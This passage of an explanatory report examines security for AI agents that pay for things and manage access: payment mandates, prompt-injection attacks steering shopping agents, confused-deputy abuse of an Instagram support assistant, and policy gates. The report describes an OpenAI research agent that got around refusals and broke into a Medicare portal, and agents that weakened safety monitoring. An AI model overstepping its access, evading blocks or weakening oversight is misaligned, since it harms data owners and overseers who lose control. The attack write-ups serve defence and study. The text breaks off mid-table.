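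It is easier to prevent confusion between orders than to stop the wrong party from submitting a payment. Each authorization contains a one-time number that the signer chooses, usually at random. If the wallet instead uses a hash of the mandate's terms as that number, the merchant can recompute it and see which order the payment belongs to. Controlling who may submit the payment generally takes an extra contract between the payer and the merchant. MandateLock, a contract the researchers built for this purpose, rejected all 10,800 altered mandates they tried and raised the cost of a payment from $0.00072 to $0.00090. However, the payer now signs a payment to the lock. In the researchers' test with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed the lock's address and did not name the merchant, which made it harder for users to see whom they were paying.

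Sellers are at risk too. For *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent more than 25,000 payment requests across local and public test networks and tried some of the attacks on four live services. They also found 11 vulnerabilities in an audit of three software kits and the live services. Servers that released data before the payment was final went unpaid up to 5.18% of the time, even with an honest facilitator. On one live service, a single payment bought 248 responses because the server did not record the payment as used. Web caches sometimes served paid content to people who had not paid.

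The buyer can lose as well. On a public test network, Li and colleagues submitted a buyer's payment before the facilitator could, and the buyer paid but received nothing. They also rewrote one seller's description in a simulated service directory, and agents then chose that seller 71.8% of the time. No payment limit prevents this second attack, because the agent picks the wrong seller before it signs anything.

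#### Gaps in the checks themselves

A limit can also fail because the software compares the wrong things. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models x402, ACP, AP2 and the Machine Payments Protocol, another web payment standard, in Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of events the model allows would break a stated rule. A typical rule is that a server must not deliver anything before the blockchain has confirmed the payment. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 were new findings, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP.

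When AP2's Python library checks a merchant against the list of permitted merchants, it compares fixed identifiers only if both the merchant and the list entry have one. Otherwise it compares names and websites, so a different merchant that gives the same name and website passes the check. The library also has a function that can verify a payment without comparing it with the final order if the developer doesn't supply the expected value. In ACP, one of the two interfaces lets software retry a purchase without the identifier that would reveal the repeat, so a customer could pay twice.

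Jiang and colleagues note that their findings concern specifications and published code. A payment company may have added its own checks, so a violation found in the model may not be possible in a live system.

### A dearer pair of shoes within the limit

Suppose every check works as intended. A user authorises an agent to buy running shoes in size 10, for up to $150, from one named shop, and then goes to work. The shop lists a $95 pair that fits the request and another pair at $145. The shop falsely claims in the $145 pair's description that the cheaper model is discontinued and that this one replaces it. The agent believes the claim and buys the $145 pair.

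| Check | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved this agent's key | Credential provider and merchant | Pass |
| The open mandates are still valid | Credential provider and merchant | Pass |
| The shop is on the user's list | Credential provider | Pass |
| The price is at most $150 | Credential provider | Pass, at $145 |
| The goods meet the user's conditions | Merchant | Pass: running shoes, size 10 |
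| The mandates and the token match the signed order | Merchant and its processor | Pass |
| The user would have chosen this pair | Nobody | No check |

The shop itself checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks only the payment. A dishonest shop could therefore have skipped its check and sent size 8.

Having the user present might not have helped much. The trusted surface would have accurately shown the $145 pair, and the user might well have approved it without learning that the $95 pair was in stock.

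The signatures in this purchase are all genuine, and they prove that the user authorised up to $150 at this shop and that the agent spent $145 there. But the agent chose the more expensive pair before it signed anything, while reading text the shop had written, so the signatures can't prove that the user wanted that pair.

### How often merchant text changes a purchase

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often this kind of steering works. They ran Google's AP2 sample software, version 0.2, unmodified on their own machine, with 51 fictional users and a malicious merchant who could write anything in the product descriptions. They tested three kinds of attack on small, cheap Gemini models from the same line as the samples' default.

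| Attack | What the merchant's text leads the agent to do | Model and number of scenarios | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 50 | 90% |
| Branded Whisper | Assemble an order that differs from the listing, for example with an extra item or a higher price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 50 | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | Choose the dearer of two listed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 90 | 73.3% |

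The researchers reached the 90% and 56% success rates by rewording the attacks over three rounds. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. A real attacker could also refine the wording, but a first attempt would succeed less often. Vault Whisper exposed only labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", and the sample lacked an ordinary check that the logged-in user owns the account, which would have stopped the attack. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when Louck and colleagues wrote the paper.

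The shoe purchase is an example of Selection Whisper, the hardest of these attacks to defend against. Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper plant instructions in the description, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Selection Whisper uses only a false claim about stock or about which product replaced another. An agent can't ignore what merchants write about stock, because it needs that information to shop.

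Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were no safer, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the more expensive product 67.1% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so 41.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2% of scenarios. In the others, Claude refused to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third product. In a related test of 27 models, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, resisted almost as well, failing 3.1% of the time. So models can be made to verify a merchant's claims, but a company that publishes a payment protocol can't choose which model its partners use.

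Google's own consumer assistant rejected the misleading sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but when the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product when the sentence was removed from an otherwise identical page. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. This matters for shopping agents because they read merchants' claims on web pages.

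### What a stricter protocol can catch

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, A-VIP, which adds three checks to AP2.

Under A-VIP, the agent submits the identifier of the current session instead of specifying whose payment methods it wants. The server uses the identifier to look up the user and returns a single-use token tied to that session, order and merchant. This stops Vault Whisper because the agent cannot name another user in its request.

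A-VIP also records each product and price as the merchant displays them. It rejects an order if an item was never displayed, a price has changed, the quantity exceeds the request, the total is wrong, or the payee is not the merchant who displayed the product. In the tests, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered order and blocked no legitimate orders. An attacker's wording of a product description doesn't affect the checks because they don't use the description.

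They also accepted all 68 orders that Selection Whisper had corrupted. This is correct behaviour, because each order contained a listed product at its listed price. For these orders, A-VIP relies on a third check, which compares the price with that of the cheapest product that meets the request and prompts the user to confirm if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. It prompted the user for all 68. It also did so for all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the user had stated no budget, and for none of the eight where the user had stated one.

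Louck and colleagues recommend that users state a budget, which they think avoids the unnecessary questions and keeps the protection, but the shoe purchase suggests that a budget doesn't always protect the user. The user's budget is $150, so under the rule as they describe it, A-VIP would not ask about the $145 pair, and the agent would buy it even though it is the more expensive one. A budget prevents steering only when it is close to the price of what the user wants, and a shopper often doesn't know that price beforehand. Even when A-VIP does ask, the question protects the user only if they read it before agreeing.

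According to Louck and colleagues, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces proof of what a user authorised, which helps in a later dispute but does not prevent the purchase.

### How far limits bound the loss

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandate to bound the worst case when an agent makes a poor purchase.

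This is a good answer for the shoes. The user has overspent by $50 and could not have lost more than $150 on the order, a risk plenty of people would accept to avoid shopping. But the answer works only if somebody has set limits, they are the limits the user meant, and the agent can use them only once.

#### A sample agent with no limits

Google supplies two sample shopping agents with AP2 v0.2. Louck and colleagues found that the agent for purchases made with the user present puts no constraints in either mandate. The software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty, so every order passes. The researchers measured the 90% and 56% figures on this agent.

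Google's omission of constraints here is partly defensible, because the user sees the finished order and AP2 intends constraints mainly for users who are away. A user who reads the order carefully would notice an added item or a strange total, but not Vault Whisper. Constraints would not stop Vault Whisper either, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists. Developers also tend to copy samples, and one who starts from this agent and later lets it buy unattended would have to remember to add the limits.

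The other sample agent, which makes purchases while the user is away, does set a list of permitted merchants and an allowed range for the amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two constraints to the corrupted orders that 27 models had produced in an earlier test. The merchant list blocked all 634 orders that sent the money to someone else. An amount limit equal to the listed price blocked all 534 orders with inflated prices and all 567 in which the agent had chosen a more expensive product. That limit blocked none of the 597 orders with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. A looser limit also let the more expensive products through. The researchers have not yet run Selection Whisper live against this second agent, so its success rate there is unknown.

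These results mostly support AP2's designers. Constraints do what the specification promises when somebody sets them tightly.

#### A limit that the merchant widened

An attacker can also influence the limit before the user signs it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, rates eight of them High in at least one of five ways of deploying it, and demonstrates attacks covering all eight.

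In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while the user is away. Part of the agent is supposed to flag any proposed mandate that exceeds the user's limit, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant claims a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and says it will name the payee at checkout. The agent's software copies the $80 into the open mandate and doesn't restrict the payee. The trusted surface shows the $80 limit and the unrestricted payee, describing them as checkout headroom, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

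In this case, the credential provider correctly enforces the limit, but the limit is the merchant's rather than the user's. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface use ordinary code to compare the mandate with the user's original figure and refuse any higher maximum the user did not explicitly authorise. It should also display the exact maximum and indicate when the mandate does not restrict the payee.

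The count of eight High threats depends on the scoring method. Each score averages a standard severity rating with a rating for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. For example, the merchant's influence on the text the agent reads before signing scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7. The scores apply to a company with no defences of its own. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues built their own. They showed what an attacker could do but did not measure how often such attacks happen.

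#### Using one mandate twice

A $150 limit protects the user much less if the agent can use it several times. Lan, Kaul and colleagues studied the earlier version of AP2 in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026). They pointed out that agents often retry a failed step or run several tasks at once, and may submit the same valid mandate again even without an attacker. In their simulations, checking only the signature and expiry date caught none of these repeats. Adding a single-use number and a check that the merchant and task were the ones the user had authorised stopped every repeated or redirected payment they tried. The checks took about 4 milliseconds.

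Version 0.2 of AP2 ties each closed mandate to its open one. It also adds a rule that an agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it holds a receipt showing that the first one failed. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and everyone is supposed to treat the agent as a potential attacker under AP2. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification does not require them to. If none of them rejects the overlap, a misled agent could buy several pairs of shoes at up to $150 each.

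The manufacturer's mandate also needs a total budget. With only a limit of €20,000 an invoice, an agent that handles forty invoices a day could pay out €800,000 daily. A budget still would not prevent an overpayment to Northgate when the agent overlooks the credit note. But unlike the shopper, the company already holds the order, the delivery note and the credit note, so ordinary software could calculate what it owes and set that as the mandate's maximum before the agent drafts the payment.

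## When agents grant, change or revoke other people's access

A payment mandate can cap a loss by limiting the amount an agent can spend, but access has no amount to limit, so the loss from a wrong grant can't be capped this way. An agent that administers access also needs strong rights of its own, usually stronger than those of the people who ask it for help.

### The confused deputy

The right to grant, change or revoke other people's access exposes an agent to the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program with strong rights to use them for the wrong party. In the standard example, from 1988, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) had the right to write to a protected billing file. A user without that right asked the compiler to write there, and it did, because its own rights covered the file and no program checked the user's.

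Agents are especially prone to using their own access rights on behalf of people who lack them. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) explains that a direct API call carries the caller's identity, but a chat message doesn't. Unless another program attaches that identity before the tool call runs, the system checks only the agent's rights. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent misuse those rights, though sometimes a direct request is enough.

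Instagram's owner, Meta, had an AI support assistant for people locked out of their accounts. In the spring of 2026, attackers used it to get password reset links for other people's accounts. They named an account, supplied their own email address and asked for a link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the assistant worked as intended, and the fault was in separate code that should have compared the new address with the one on file.

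The attacks began around April 17, according to a filing in Maine reported in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), and Meta discovered the flaw on May 31. The filing lists 20,225 people as potentially affected. The true number could be smaller because some owners may have reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. Reports differ on whether a second login factor protected accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely, while Meta told the attorney general that they could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. Meta has the logs to check this, but it also has an interest in describing the flaw narrowly.

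Stack Overflow argues that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong and refused. People fall for such stories too, though probably not thousands of times in six weeks. Stack Overflow proposes that the reset function check, from the logged-in session, that the person asking owns the account. That works for most changes to access but not for account recovery, because someone who is locked out has no logged-in session. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified, which is a better check for account recovery because the attacker's wording cannot affect either one.

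### One access request, step by step

An agent can also misuse its rights without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, described a test of his team's assistant, which could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, instead of filing a request, the assistant called the application's permission endpoint, which changes who may see what. Nobody had told it to. Vuppala doesn't say whether the call succeeded.

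He then describes a design in which it would fail. A hypothetical employee, Emily, asks the company's assistant for permission to view a dashboard about a customer called Acme.

1. The workflow takes Emily's identity from her login and uses a trusted link to find her account in the dashboard application. Nothing she types in the chat can change who she is.
2. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what Emily may know about. If two match, it asks her to choose. From then on, the workflow uses the dashboard's system identifier, since display names can change.
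3. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
4. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. For a riskier request, she would have to use something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check.
5. The workflow records a single-use authority that names the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.
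6. The request system compares the submission with the record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, it receives the same number and creates no second request.
7. A designated approver decides.
8. A separate provisioning service reads the approved details from the record, and ignores anything the agent says about them. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, then asks the application to grant access.
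9. The agent checks whether Emily's own account can now open the dashboard. A missing licence could still block her.

The eighth step blocks the shortcut from the test. The provisioning service holds the only credential that can change permissions, and the agent never sees it. Suppose Emily adds that the owner is away and asks the agent to just let her in. If the agent calls the permission endpoint, the application identifies the caller as the assistant, which may only look up permissions, and refuses the call. It would also refuse if a planted document had prompted the call. The refusal goes into a log that the agent cannot edit.

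The eighth step also keeps the approval separate from the allowance. If Emily moves off the Acme account while her request is waiting, the approval still exists, but the provisioning service pauses the grant for review.

Vuppala recommends testing the design with three runs of the same request: one with a proper approval, one in which the agent tries to grant access directly, and one in which the tracking number gets lost on its way back. Emily's permissions should change only after the approver's decision, and the third run should leave exactly one request in the system. He supports the design with reasoning alone and reports no measurements.

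In his example, the authority to submit the request expires, but he gives no end date for the access itself. Emily needs the dashboard for a meeting tomorrow, so her permission could end tomorrow night. Software can enforce that end date, so nobody has to remember to remove the permission. Products already support automatic end dates. Okta's *Manage AI agents*, from a company that sells login and access software, describes approvals that let employees use agents and lapse automatically after a set period.

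### When an agent gets around a refusal

Vuppala's design relies on the application to refuse calls reliably. In June 2026, only one of two Australian systems kept out an internal OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around blocks that had been telling it "no".

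OpenAI explained the method in an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The server was the confused deputy because it had rights over its own files, and an outsider with no such rights got it to use them. Narrower credentials would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't use any.

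The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, according to Jose and Thomas. More troubling, OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach, although its security team had documented it by August 12. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. Australian systems had not detected the breach. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

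On October 20, OpenAI described two internal cases in which agents mistook routine coding instructions for permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### What deployed agents may change without approval

Several companies sell agents that help administer access, and these agents differ in how much they may do alone. Microsoft offers one for its Entra login service that checks once a day for new users, applications and agents that no conditional access policy covers. These policies set the conditions for logging in, such as a second factor or an approved device. By default, the agent can create a new policy without approval, but only in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without blocking anyone. An administrator must approve any change to an existing policy.

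According to Microsoft, when a new policy is ready to take effect, the agent can propose a five-phase rollout that starts with small, low-risk groups, and an administrator has to accept the plan. A company can also connect the agent to ServiceNow, a system for tracking change requests. The agent then monitors a change request and can make the change itself once somebody approves it. Anyone who can approve the request in ServiceNow can therefore, in effect, change who may log in.

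Microsoft has given its other access agents less authority. One investigates up to 100 users whose accounts show signs of compromise, but an administrator must manually approve its suggestions. Another recommended whether people should keep access they already had. A fixed scoring method produced each recommendation, and the language model wrote the explanation and discussed it with the reviewer. The reviewer then made the decision under their own identity. After customer feedback, Microsoft decided not to release that agent fully and set its public trial to end on March 27, 2026.

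Other products grant or remove access with no person involved. Siit's *App Access Request Automation* advertises an agent that works out from an employee's chat message which permissions they need. Low-risk requests go through automatically, and requests for sensitive access go to a manager. Okta advertises software that detects access changes nobody approved and revokes them in real time. Both descriptions come from the vendors and don't include error rates. Wrongly granting access to a harmless design tool matters little. The risk of automatic revocation depends on whose access the software removes, even though it looks safer than automatic granting.

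### Taking access back

Revoking access takes seconds, but it doesn't undo what the holder has already seen or changed. When Meta discovered the Instagram attacks, it disabled the assistant, cancelled the outstanding reset links and put every potentially affected account behind a security check. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. They could have read private messages. Thieves also resold some short, sought-after usernames on Telegram, and The Decoder reported that two of these were together worth more than $1 million.

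The time during which the wrong person can use a grant has two parts:

exposure = time until someone notices + time until the revocation takes effect

The second part exists because applications often accept a signed token that the login service issued earlier, checking only its signature and expiry time, instead of consulting the service each time somebody opens a page. If Emily's token lasts an hour and an administrator revokes her access five minutes after she receives it, such an application will keep admitting her for another 55 minutes. Applications may also cache permission lists, which adds to the delay.

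One remedy is for the login service to notify applications as soon as a person's or an agent's access should end. Okta's *The role of AI in IAM* recommends two standards for this, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which allow revocation in near-real time "where supported". An application that doesn't support them keeps accepting the old token until it expires. An agent that revokes access should therefore reverse Vuppala's last check and confirm that the person can no longer open the resource before reporting that access has ended.

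At Instagram, the first part lasted about six weeks, far longer than the second. Shortening a token's life from an hour to five minutes would achieve little in a case like that. An end date on an ordinary grant is more useful, because it limits the exposure even if nobody notices the mistake. An end date would not have helped Instagram's users, because the attackers had taken over the owners' own accounts, which have no end date.

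#### Locking out the wrong people

Wrongly revoking access immediately harms someone who was entitled to it. An employee may miss a deadline, for example, or a customer may be unable to reach an account, and restoring the permission does not make up for the lost time. An end date can cause the same harm if an engineer's four-hour grant runs out in the middle of a repair. The engineer therefore needs a warning and a quick way to renew the grant.

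Meta's clean-up probably inconvenienced some rightful owners, since its count of potentially affected accounts included some that their owners may have reset themselves. That was reasonable, given the need to shut out the thieves. Recovering lost accounts was a larger problem. According to The Decoder, owners couldn't reach a person through the normal support channels, and the manual review took days. If a company lets an agent remove access, the people it locks out need a way to appeal that doesn't go through the same agent.

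The worst mistake an agent can make with access is to lock out the people who could undo the mistake. Suppose an agent activates a policy that requires an approved device, and none of the administrators' laptops qualifies. The administrators then cannot log in to turn the policy off. Companies therefore keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for when ordinary logins fail. Microsoft advises excluding these accounts from conditional access policies so that a misconfigured policy cannot block them.

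An emergency account looks like one that somebody forgot to delete, because it has strong rights and nobody may have logged in to it for months. Microsoft's withdrawn review agent used inactivity as one of its signals. An agent that removed access just because it was unused could delete the company's only way back in.

Administrators can tell the Conditional Access agent to exclude a "Break Glass" group of emergency accounts from its policies by typing the instruction into a custom instructions field. The software validates the group's name, but Microsoft describes the field as a prompt, so the exclusion depends on the model following the instruction. Report-only mode and the administrator's approval can still prevent a bad suggestion from causing a lockout. If an agent can enforce changes without approval, the company should give it credentials that cannot affect the emergency accounts.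 The company should also set an alert for every login to those accounts, because a thief could use them to bypass the usual checks.

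## Checking an action just before it takes effect

A company sets an agent's credentials and mandates before the agent starts work, when nobody knows exactly what it will propose. A policy gate checks each action when the agent proposes it, and a well-designed gate checks again just before the action takes effect. The gate can use facts that did not exist when the company issued the credential, such as how much the agent has already paid out that day.

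### What a gate receives and returns

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gate for business decisions such as insurance payouts and loans. The paper's running example is a claims agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior colleague's review. The gate needs several inputs for each proposed action.

| Input | In the claims example |
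|---|---|
| Action and parameters | Pay $4,800 on this claim |
| Actor | The claims agent, which has authority below $5,000 |
| Case state | The damage estimate, the documents received and all earlier decisions |
| Policy version | The payout rules that apply to this claim on this date |
| Reversibility | Whether the insurer could undo the payment or make it good |

An actor's credential may let it do things it has no authority to do. A junior employee's login may be able to release a payment that only a senior employee is allowed to approve, so the gate has to check both the credential and the authority.

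The gate compares these values with written rules and does not call a model. A model may have extracted the figure from the damage estimate earlier, but the gate receives only the recorded figure. The gate therefore always gives the same answer for the same records and the same version of the rules, so an auditor can rerun the decision later. An attacker's wording cannot affect the result unless it changes one of the recorded values.

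Besides allowing or refusing an action, the gate can allow it under monitoring, request missing evidence, send it to a reviewer, or pause it until someone settles which rules apply. When several rules apply, the gate applies the strictest result. A doubt that would lead only to monitoring for a reversible action leads to a review if the action is irreversible.

Gates are most useful where the tool doesn't enforce the company's policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline's cancellation tool that checks only that a reservation exists. If the fare rules forbid the cancellation, the tool cancels anyway and returns no error, so neither the agent nor the airline notices. If a tool already checks the policy, a gate in front of it just repeats the check.

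In a test of such a gate, the agent model gpt-4.1-mini made wrongful changes in 29 of 80 simulated customer-service conversations, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). The gate caught 21 of the 29 and raised no objection in the 51 conversations without wrongful changes. It also gave the agent reasons for its refusals. After the gate refused one cancellation that the policy did not allow, the agent then explained to the simulated customer why none of the four exceptions applied.

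Gates also work well against crude theft by prompt injection. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written policies into gates and tests it against attacks that try to make agents send money to an attacker or use the attacker's credential. The agents attempted such a call in 183 attack runs, and the gate blocked every one.

### An approval that goes out of date

Suppose the claims agent approves the payout at $4,800, which is within its authority. Before the insurer sends the money, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The agent's approval was valid when given, but it no longer justifies paying. Bhadane and colleagues call this the evaluation–execution gap. It can occur in any process where time passes between a decision and its effect.

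Their remedy is to record everything the gate used to reach its decision, and to cancel the allowance if any of it changes:

1. The agent proposes the payout, and the gate allows it. The gate stores the amount, the $5,000 threshold, the agent's authority, the evidence and the version of each rule.
2. The revised estimate arrives and enters a log that only accepts additions.
3. The amount is one of the stored inputs, so the gate marks its decision as out of date and withdraws the allowance. The approval stays on file.
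4. The gate decides again using $7,200 and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The payment waits.
5. The reviewer's decision enters the log. The gate checks all the requirements again and, if the claim meets them, issues a new allowance.
6. Immediately before paying, the program that holds the payment credential asks the gate whether the allowance is still current.

No relevant change must enter the log between the last check and the payment, or the payment could go through based on an outdated check. Databases have long used a similar method, in which a transaction records the values it reads and fails if another transaction has changed them.

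If somebody later corrects the estimate back to $4,800, the old allowance stays cancelled and the gate has to decide again. An estimate that goes up and comes back down is a good reason to look at the claim a second time.

A simpler gate that only compared the amount with $5,000 again before paying would also catch this change. The stored inputs matter more when the latest figures all look acceptable. For example, if a senior reviewer approves $7,200 and a police report then names a different driver, a gate that checks only the amount and the approval would let the payment through, because neither has changed. A gate that had recorded the driver's identity as an input would stop the payment.

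#### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 cases, 27 with specified failures and 15 without. They compared it with a gate that decides once and does not recheck.

| Result | Gate that decides once | Gate that rechecks after a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
| Effects compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
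| Actions that took effect when they should not have, of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The one compensated action was still valid when the gate released it, but the case changed before the outside system finished carrying it out. A gate can't prevent such a change, however quickly it checks.

These results show that the design works as intended, but not how well it would work in an insurance company. The researchers wrote the cases and the rules, scripted the agent's proposals, and deliberately chose a comparator that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that a gate that only reapplied the current policy before each action could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. Two of the four researchers list email addresses at a runtime-control company.

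The share of proposals that went to a person rose from 12% to 33%. A scripted test cannot predict the real figure, but the increase could be a serious cost because an insurer might have to hire reviewers. The unnecessary hold is a small example of the added work. The gate cancelled an allowance because a claim's amount had changed, then had to reissue it because the new amount was within the same authority limit.

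The number of cancellations depends on which changes count as relevant. In a separate test of five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, a gate that treated every change to the file as relevant reconsidered its decisions 74 times and cancelled five valid approvals. The selective gate did neither, but the researchers had told it which facts mattered. If a company leaves the driver's identity off the list of relevant facts, the gate will not cancel the outdated approval in the police-report example.

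### Permission for one exact action

Financial agents have the same problem on a shorter timescale, because a price or a risk limit can change within seconds. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SAGE-Fin, which issues a receipt for each permitted action and checks the receipt against current conditions when the agent uses it. They issued eight valid receipts, then made an adverse change to the conditions behind each one. SAGE-Fin rejected all eight.

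Their 616 test cases also included 587 actions that the full rules forbid. A version that checked only when issuing the receipt approved 61 of these. The full version approved none, but that was guaranteed because its own rules defined which actions counted as forbidden. SAGE-Fin's check on customer-service replies later handled real requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform, but Tang and colleagues published no error rates from that deployment. SAGE-Fin's checks on trades are still a prototype.

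SAGE-Fin also separates progress towards an action from permission to take it. In one test, an agent had reserved part of the risk budget for a trade in Apple shares, but the gate rejected the trade because the evidence for it was out of date and it lacked risk controls. Without this separation, a trading desk could easily mistake the reservation for an approval.

The SAGE-Fin prototype does not stop an agent from using the same receipt twice for the same action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an execution grant, a single-use permission for one exact action. If somebody changes the recipient of a transfer from Alice to Bob, the grant no longer matches and the gate must decide again. Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status can't support a grant. A department may add conditions to the company's basic policy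 but may not weaken it.

In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and no action took effect after a revocation. The researchers, who work for a security company, ran these trials on a small model that kept all its grants in one computer's memory. A bank with gates on several servers would need every gate to check the same record of used grants, which is harder to build.

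### Ten payments of $4,900

An agent can also follow the $5,000 rule on every payment and still defeat its purpose. For example, it could make ten payments of $4,900 each, for a total of $49,000. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which three purchases of $90 each stay within a limit of $100 per purchase but together exceed a daily limit of $250. A gate that checks each purchase separately would allow all three.

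Splitting payments can be innocent, since a large job may produce many invoices, but attackers also do it deliberately. In one of the *NOMOS* tests, the user had only asked a question, but hidden instructions told the agent to pay in instalments, and it sent four payments of $10,000. The gate allowed all four because the recipients were in the account's transaction history and the gate's rules treated known payees as safe.

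The gate can catch the ten payments only if it keeps a record of what it has already allowed. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, adds each new request to the day's recorded spending and blocks it if the total would exceed the daily budget. With a daily budget of $20,000, such a gate would allow four of the payments, totaling $19,600, and refuse the fifth, which would bring the total to $24,500.

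Someone must also decide which payments count toward the same total. A separate budget for each supplier won't catch a thief who has opened ten supplier accounts, while a single budget for all suppliers may block legitimate payments on a busy day. If the total resets at midnight, an agent could make four payments just before then and four more just after. A company will probably need several totals, such as one for each invoice, one for each recipient and one for the agent as a whole.

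#### Two agents at the same time

Suppose three payments have brought recorded spending to $14,700, and two agents each propose another payment of $4,900. Both checks run before either new payment is recorded. Each check adds $4,900 to $14,700 and gets $19,600, which is within the budget, so both payments go out and the company's total spending reaches $24,500.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error with agents spending money on calls to AI models. When several agents shared a budget and nothing coordinated their checks, they overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes each agent wait while another checks and updates the total, they overspent in none. Khan also traced 11 reported incidents in public software projects to the same error.

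The gate must therefore set the money aside at the same moment as it checks:

settled payments + reserved payments + new payment ≤ budget

The first agent's $4,900 becomes a reservation. The second check then gives $14,700 + $4,900 + $4,900 = $24,500, so the gate blocks the second payment. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling agents' use of computing resources, likewise reserves the most an operation could use before starting it, and replaces the reservation with the actual amount afterwards. The cost of an AI call is unknown beforehand, so this can tie up a lot of money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost. A payment's amount is known in advance, so the insurer would reserve only what it is about to pay.

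#### When a payment times out

A retry can also cause a payment to go out twice. Suppose an agent sends a supplier $4,900 and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment, may still be processing it, or may never have received the request. If the agent retries, the company may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the supplier may not be paid at all.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and other work. The agents had instructions to perform each action exactly once. The strongest models usually checked whether the first request had worked before repeating it. This check helped more with some failures than with others.

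| What went wrong | Runs in which the strongest models duplicated the action |
|---|---|
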